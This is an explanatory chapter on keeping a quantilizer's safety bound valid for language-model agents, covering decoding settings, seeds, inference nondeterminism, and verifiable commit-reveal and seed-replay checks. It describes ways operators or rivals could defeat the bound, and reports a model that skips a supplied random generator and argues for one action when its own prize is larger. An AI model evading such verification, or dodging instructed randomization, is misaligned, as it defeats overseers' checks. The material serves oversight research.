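The guarantee also assumes that designers know the transition probabilities and how often the reference policy visits each state. And because the penalty applies to individual states, it doesn't cover a harmful pattern of trades unless each state includes a record of all the trades so far. Designers could define states that way, but after a million minutes there would be 2^1,000,000 of them, too many even for an algorithm that processes each one quickly.

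## How language-model systems draw outputs, and how a draw can be checked

Nobody can list every possible plan for a large task, but a language model can assign a probability to any text and sample texts according to those probabilities. A quantilizer could therefore use a language model as its base distribution, γ. Whether people should trust the model's typical outputs is a separate question. The guarantee also requires the outputs to be real draws from γ, which depends on the software around the model.

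### From probabilities to text

A language model generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it calculates a score for every token in its vocabulary, and a softmax turns the scores into probabilities. A separate program, the decoder, picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the model again.

A setting called temperature changes the probabilities before the pick. The decoder divides every score by the temperature, so a value below 1 favours the likeliest tokens and a value above 1 spreads the probability out. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, give the example of a customer-support agent with four possible next tokens, each standing for an action:

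| Temperature | Look up the order | Escalate the case | Ask for clarification | Deny the request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 86.9% | 8.7% | 4.3% | 0.1% |
| 1 | 63.7% | 20.2% | 14.2% | 1.9% |
| 2 | 45.3% | 25.5% | 21.4% | 7.9% |

At temperature 1, the decoder draws each token from the model's own probabilities. As the temperature approaches 0, sampling approaches greedy decoding, which always takes the most likely token and involves no random draw.

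In top-p truncation, the decoder keeps tokens in order, starting with the most likely, until their probabilities add up to p. It then discards the rest and scales up the probabilities of the tokens it kept. In an example from Google Cloud's *Content generation parameters*, three tokens have probabilities of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and p is 0.5. The decoder keeps only the first two, and their probabilities double to 0.6 and 0.4. This rule resembles a quantilizer's, except that it ranks tokens by base probability instead of proxy utility.

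### What the settings do to the bound

Let γ be the model's output distribution at temperature 1 with no truncation. The probability of a text is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so a small change to each token's probability becomes a very large change over a long text.

Suppose greedy decoding writes 200 tokens, each with probability 0.9. Sampling from the model's distribution would produce exactly this text with probability 0.9^200, or about 7 in 10 billion. Greedy decoding produces it every time, which is about 1.4 billion times as often.

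Top-p truncation at 0.95 keeps tokens with a total probability of at least 0.95, so no token becomes more than 1/0.95 times as likely. A 200-token output can therefore become at most 1/0.95^200, or about 28,500, times as likely. It reaches that limit only if the kept tokens' probabilities add up to exactly 0.95 at every step. They often add up to more, because a token with a probability of 0.99, for example, can't be partly removed. If they added up to 0.99 at every step, the factor would be about 7.5.

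The factor for a given setting depends on the model's probabilities. Suppose every step offers two tokens, with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1:

| Setting | Probabilities after the setting | Largest factor over 200 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature 1 | 0.9 and 0.1 | 1 |
| Top-p of 0.95 | 0.9 and 0.1 | 1 |
| Temperature 0.5 | 0.988 and 0.012 | About 120 million |
| Top-p of 0.9 | 1 and 0 | About 1.4 billion |
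| Greedy decoding | 1 and 0 | About 1.4 billion |
| Temperature 2 | 0.75 and 0.25 | About 4 × 10^79 |

The higher temperature in the last row makes the output more random, but it also makes unlikely tokens 2.5 times as likely. A text made up of 200 such tokens therefore becomes 2.5^200 times as likely. It would still almost never appear, but the bound has to allow for it because the bound covers every cost function.

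Designers can avoid these factors by choosing γ differently. If people have tested a model at a top-p of 0.95 and trust what it does there, designers can use the truncated distribution as the base distribution, and drawing from it has a factor of 1. But a team that tests with one setting and deploys with another can't assume that the average harm in its tests still applies. For example, it might test at temperature 1 and then switch to greedy decoding to get consistent answers. The setting can also change by accident. Modular's *SamplingParamsGenerationConfigDefaults* describes inference software that can read its default settings from a file supplied with the model, so replacing the model may change the decoding too.

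### Where the random numbers come from

A decoder can draw a token much as a quantilizer can draw an action, by lining up the options and taking the one at a random point supplied by a pseudorandom generator. Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025) say in *DiFR* that most modern inference engines use another method, Gumbel-Max, because it runs faster on graphics chips. Gumbel-Max adds random noise to each token's score and takes the token with the highest total, which gives every token the same probability as the first method. With either method, the generator's state determines the output once everything else is fixed, as Hydari and Iqbal point out about sampling in general.

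That state starts from a seed, and the default seed varies by system and version. In vLLM, a widely used program for running language models, the global seed is 0 unless the user sets another. vLLM's *Reproducibility* page says that users can't leave it unset, because some features need separate worker processes to sample the same outputs. Results stay the same from run to run even when the temperature is above 0. An earlier vLLM page describes a default in which the seed was unset and every run came out differently. Users can also set a seed for a single request. nm-vllm's *Sampling Parameters*, which documents an older variant of vLLM, lists no seed by default, while Modular's *SamplingParams* shows a seed that the software fills in automatically.

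If an operator installs vLLM and doesn't change the global seed, the random number generator starts from a publicly known value. To reproduce the draws, a rival would also need to know which requests the server had handled since it started, and in what order. That may be hard to learn on a busy public server, but it may not be for an agent that restarts every morning and runs the same routine. If the rival can also influence how harmful each action is, a known seed can void the bound.

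### Variation that isn't sampling

A language model often gives different answers to the same question even under greedy decoding. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) traces this variation to rounding rather than random sampling. Computers round after each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. The order depends on how many requests the server is processing together, and therefore on what other users are doing.

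The researchers asked a large open model, Qwen3-235B, to talk about the physicist Richard Feynman. They did this 1,000 times with greedy decoding and got 80 different texts. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. Starting at the next token, 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 gave it as "New York City".

These outputs are not draws from the model's distribution. Rounding errors are small, so they can presumably change a greedy choice only when two tokens are almost tied. A sampler would have picked two such tokens about equally often, not 992 times and 8 times. Its outputs would probably also have differed somewhere in the first 102 tokens. If one token has a probability of 0.7 and another 0.3, rounding errors will almost never make greedy decoding select the second, however many times the operator runs the model.

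When the decoder does sample, rounding slightly distorts the probabilities it samples from. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) measured this on several kinds of chip and found a significant effect on probabilities between 0.2 and 0.8 and a negligible one near 0 or 1. But even a negligible change can alter a very small probability by a large factor. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) cites earlier findings that a model's accuracy on the same test can vary by ten percentage points or more, even between greedy runs. It also notes that OpenAI offers a seed setting but warns that identical requests may still produce different outputs.

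Operators can remove this variation. When Thinking Machines Lab replaced the relevant routines with ones that always add in the same order, all 1,000 texts were identical. In a speed test with a smaller model, the replacement took 42 seconds instead of 26. vLLM now offers a similar option, but its results are repeatable only on the same hardware and version. Removing the variation suits a quantilizer because all the randomness then comes from the generator, where somebody can check it.

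### Asking a model to choose at random

A designer might skip the generator, let a language model rank the 100 eligible actions, and tell it to pick one at random. The decoder then draws from the probabilities the model assigns to the possible answers, which can be very uneven even if the draw itself is sound.

In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, for a random whole number from 1 to 100. It answered 42 in 78 per cent of 200 calls. When they told it not to pick 42, it picked 37 in 52 per cent of calls. An agent that chose among its eligible actions this way would take the action ranked 42nd 78 per cent of the time. In the running example, that is 780 times the action's base probability, so the ceiling would be 780 instead of 10.

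Newer models have the same problem. In *Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players*, Zhao, Du and Wang (2026) tested 11 models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 15 standard distributions. When asked for one number at a time, 1,000 times over, 10 of the 11 models failed the statistical test on every distribution. Models did a little better when they wrote all 1,000 numbers in a single reply, with the best passing 40 per cent of the tests, but the median pass rate was only 7 per cent.

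In *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs*, Gu, De and colleagues (2026) show how an opponent could exploit a model that doesn't sample with the probabilities it was given. They told models to guard four servers by inspecting one at random on each request, with equal probability. An attacker who knows the guard's actual probabilities attacks the server it inspects least. If the guard inspects all four equally often at random, the attack succeeds 75 per cent of the time. Gemini 3.1 Pro inspected one server in 70 per cent of 1,024 calls and another in only 0.1 per cent, so the attack would succeed 99.9 per cent of the time.

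In the most recent of these experiments, Foster (2026), in *Do Language Models Mix?*, told six models to choose one option with a stated probability and the other option otherwise. The nine probabilities ran from 1 per cent to 99 per cent. In one version the models could call a tool that returned a random number between 0 and 1:

| Model | Average error without the tool (percentage points) | With the tool | Expected from chance alone |
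|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 16.8 | 2.1 | 2.5 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 18.7 | 2.7 | 2.5 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 15.5 | 3.0 | 2.5 |
| Gemma 4 | 17.6 | 0.9 | 1.3 |
| Qwen3.8 | 18.4 | 1.4 | 1.3 |
| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning | 18.7 | 1.0 | 1.3 |

An agent that always took the likelier option would have an error of about 15 points, and the models did nearly the same without the tool. Step-by-step reasoning increased the error. Qwen3.8's error was 9.1 points when it answered immediately and 18.4 when it reasoned first. *Failure to Mix* (2025) found a similar all-or-nothing pattern in GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

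The training that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant seems to be part of the cause. Jang and colleagues compared three assistants with their versions from before this training, and each assistant's outputs were further from the target distribution. When Gu and colleagues asked models for a random digit, the answers from the earlier versions were also closer to uniform.

A higher temperature doesn't solve the problem. For some targets, GPT-4o's highest-scoring answer was 14 units above the next. Turning that gap into a 70/30 split would take a temperature of about 17, but OpenAI allows at most 2. Gu and colleagues tried temperatures up to 10 on other models. The numbers were still biased, and many replies no longer followed the required format.

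The models seem to understand what a distribution is. When Jang and colleagues asked GPT-4o for the probabilities, it described a 70/30 split correctly, yet it picked the first option in all 200 separate calls. An agent's accurate description of the distribution it was supposed to sample from is therefore poor evidence that it sampled at random.

A model that draws fairly in one test may not do so in another. *Evaluating Stochastic Collapse and Implicit Bias in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) found that some models, when asked to toss a coin, gave heads and tails almost equally often in one language but almost always gave the same answer in another.

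### Methods that help

Showing a model its earlier choices can bring the totals closer to the requested split, but it makes the next choice easier to guess. When Foster did this with a 50/50 instruction, five of the six models came close to an even split by switching options in 80 to 99 per cent of consecutive decisions. All 48 of Gemma 4's ten-decision sequences contained exactly five of each option, whereas fair coin tosses would produce that result in about 12 of 48. A check that only counted totals would miss the switching, even though someone could guess most choices correctly by always predicting a switch.

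Other methods try to get better randomness from the model's own text. In *String Seed of Thought* (2025), the model writes a random-looking string and then derives its choice from it. *Mutual Debiasing via Dual-Seed Comparison for Probabilistic Sampling in Large Language Models* (2026) found that such strings are biased too, because models produce some characters more often than others. Its method compares two strings instead, and came closest to the target in 24 of 25 combinations of model and distribution. That ranking doesn't show that the method is accurate enough for a safety bound. The strings also get their randomness from the decoder, so a rival who can predict the decoder's random numbers can predict the choice.

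Supplying the randomness from outside works much better. Gu and colleagues found that the strongest models can convert a random number they are given into a draw from another standard distribution. Given a seed and the code of a simple generator, they can also work through the generator's steps in writing, though this is slow and fails as the calculations get harder. In Foster's experiment, the tool reduced every model's error to roughly what chance alone would produce.

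But a model that has a random number generator may not use it. Foster also had the models play a game in which a predictable player loses to a well-informed opponent. Gemma 4 called the generator in 98 per cent of decisions when the prizes were balanced, but in only 7 per cent when one of its own prizes was larger. In every reply sampled from the version of the game without the generator, it worked out the right probabilities and then argued for a single action. Whatever causes this inside the model, it is much like the behaviour of the agent that sees a random draw as a pointless risk.

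A language-model agent can't supply its own randomness just by trying to be random. It can use random numbers from outside, but designers who want the safety bound to hold shouldn't rely on the model to use them. After the model has ranked the actions, ordinary code should draw the random number and select the action.

### Proving that a draw took place

A single choice of the fiftieth-ranked action doesn't show whether an agent drew that action at random or always takes the fiftieth. A long record of the agent's choices would reveal the fixed rule, but it wouldn't reveal whether a rival knows the seed of the agent's random number generator.

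An inspector therefore needs evidence about the draw itself. Nobody should be able to predict it beforehand, and anybody should be able to reproduce it afterwards. A seed of 0 meets only the second requirement. Cryptographers have standard tools for meeting both, and the operator of the agent in the running example could use them like this:

1. Fix the ranking. The operator writes down the 100 eligible actions in order, with their base probabilities.
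2. Commit to a secret. The operator picks a random number from 00 to 99, say 58, and adds a long random string. The operator publishes a hash of the list, the number and the string together, and announces which future public random value will complete the draw.
3. Wait for the public value. Suppose its last two digits are 79.
4. Draw. The sum of 58 and 79 is 137, and its last two digits select the thirty-seventh action (00 would select the hundredth).
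5. Act, then reveal. Once the harm can no longer depend on the draw, the operator publishes the list, the number and the string. Anybody can then recompute the hash and the sum.

The published hash commits the operator to the list and the number. With a cryptographic hash function, nobody can feasibly find a different list or number that gives the same hash, so the operator can't change either one later. The long string keeps the number secret. Without the string, somebody who knew the list could hash it with each of the 100 possible numbers and see which result matched the published hash.

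Somebody could exploit the draw if any of these parts were missing. If the operator could reorder the list after the draw, they could move a favourite action to place 37. Without the public value, the operator could choose a secret number that selected the favourite. Without the secret number, everybody would know the action as soon as the public value came out, perhaps before the agent had acted.

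The sum is fair if either number is random and independent of the other. If the 100 possible public values are equally likely, so are the 100 actions, whatever secret the operator has committed to. Likewise, a biased public value does no damage if the secret is random. The scheme fails if the operator learns the public value before committing, since the operator can then pick a secret that gives the action they want. It also fails to protect against a rival who learns the secret, because the rival can work out the action as soon as the public value appears.

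The inspector needs to check that the base probabilities on the list are right and add up to at least 0.1. The operator's ranking of the actions by proxy utility doesn't need checking, because the cost bound holds for any list that respects the cap. The base probabilities are probably the harder part to verify. An operator could fill the list with 100 rewordings of one favourite plan and claim that each has a far higher base probability than it really does.

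### An operator who starts again

The operator knows the secret, so they learn the result before anyone else when the public value comes out. If they dislike it, they could claim that the server had crashed, reveal nothing and start again with a new secret. One hidden retry raises the ceiling from 10 to 20, as with any other discarded draw. The operator could also make 50 commitments for the same decision at once and reveal only the one whose result they like.

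A public log helps with both tricks. If each decision has a number and the log accepts only one commitment per number, everyone can see when a reveal is missing. The rules can then require the agent to take a harmless default action whenever the operator fails to reveal. The inspector can't always tell a server crash from a deliberate failure, but counting every unrevealed commitment as an extra draw gives a valid ceiling in both cases.

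With a verifiable random function, the operator doesn't need to make a new commitment for each draw. The operator creates a secret key and a matching public key, then publishes the public key. For any input, such as the decision number together with the public random value, the secret key produces a random-looking output and a proof. Anybody can check the proof with the public key, and only one output per input passes. The proof doesn't reveal the secret key, so later draws stay unpredictable. The operator must publish the public key before the random value appears, or they could try many keys and keep the one whose output they prefer. They can still refuse to publish an output they dislike, so the log is still needed.

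The public value usually comes from a randomness beacon, a service that publishes random numbers on a fixed schedule. NIST has run one that publishes a new value every minute. Whoever runs a beacon might see its values early or withhold one. Several organisations can reduce this risk by running a beacon together. Each holds a share of a signing key, any large enough group of them can sign the current round number, and the hash of that signature is the random value. The signature is the same whichever members sign, so a member can't change the result by refusing to take part.

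### Re-running a language model's draw

An operator can't list every text a language model might write, so they have to commit to the random seed instead. An inspector with the same model can then rerun it with that seed and compare the outputs.

Karvonen and colleagues developed a practical version of this check. The inspector runs the prompt and the finished output through a trusted copy of the model, which gives the scores at every position in one pass. The inspector then uses the seed to recreate the noise that the decoder should have added, and checks whether each token had the highest sum of score and noise. In tests on three open models, more than 98 per cent of tokens matched exactly, and rounding explained the rest. For the two smaller models, an output made with the wrong seed could be detected after about 100 to 500 tokens.

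Sharing the seed makes the check much stricter than a statistical one. Karvonen and colleagues simulated a provider who secretly ran a cheaper, compressed version of a model. The provider could adjust the temperature to make the average probability of its tokens look normal, which defeated a check based on that average. The check with a shared seed still detected the difference. Another check compares compressed records of the model's internal calculations. It can show that the right model processed a text, but not that the model wrote it, because a provider could write any text by hand and then run the model on it.

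Re-running the model shows that a text follows from a seed, but not how the provider chose the seed. A provider could try 1,000 seeds, submit the text they liked best and still pass every test, so the check also needs the commitment. For best-of-10, the operator could commit to a secret, combine it with a beacon value and hash the result with each number from 1 to 10 to get ten seeds. An inspector could then regenerate all ten candidates and confirm that the operator returned the one with the highest proxy utility. The factor stays at 10 because the operator could not choose the ten candidates.

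The method requires the model's weights, so if a company keeps them private, only an auditor given access can check it. Rare faults are also hard to detect. Karvonen and colleagues simulated a bug that, for 1 per cent of tokens, made the sampler choose between the two most likely options with equal probability. For the largest of the three models, the basic check couldn't distinguish this bug from ordinary differences between types of chip. Giving more weight to rare, large discrepancies solved the problem in that test, but a safety inspector may be looking for faults much rarer than one token in 100.

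The allowance for rounding leaves the provider some freedom too. If rounding could explain either of two choices for 2 per cent of the tokens in a 200-token text, the provider could choose freely at four places, giving 16 possible versions of each text. This could raise the ceiling for best-of-10 from 10 to roughly 160. An inspector who uses the same hardware as the provider, with software that always adds in the same order, can remove this freedom by insisting on an exact match.
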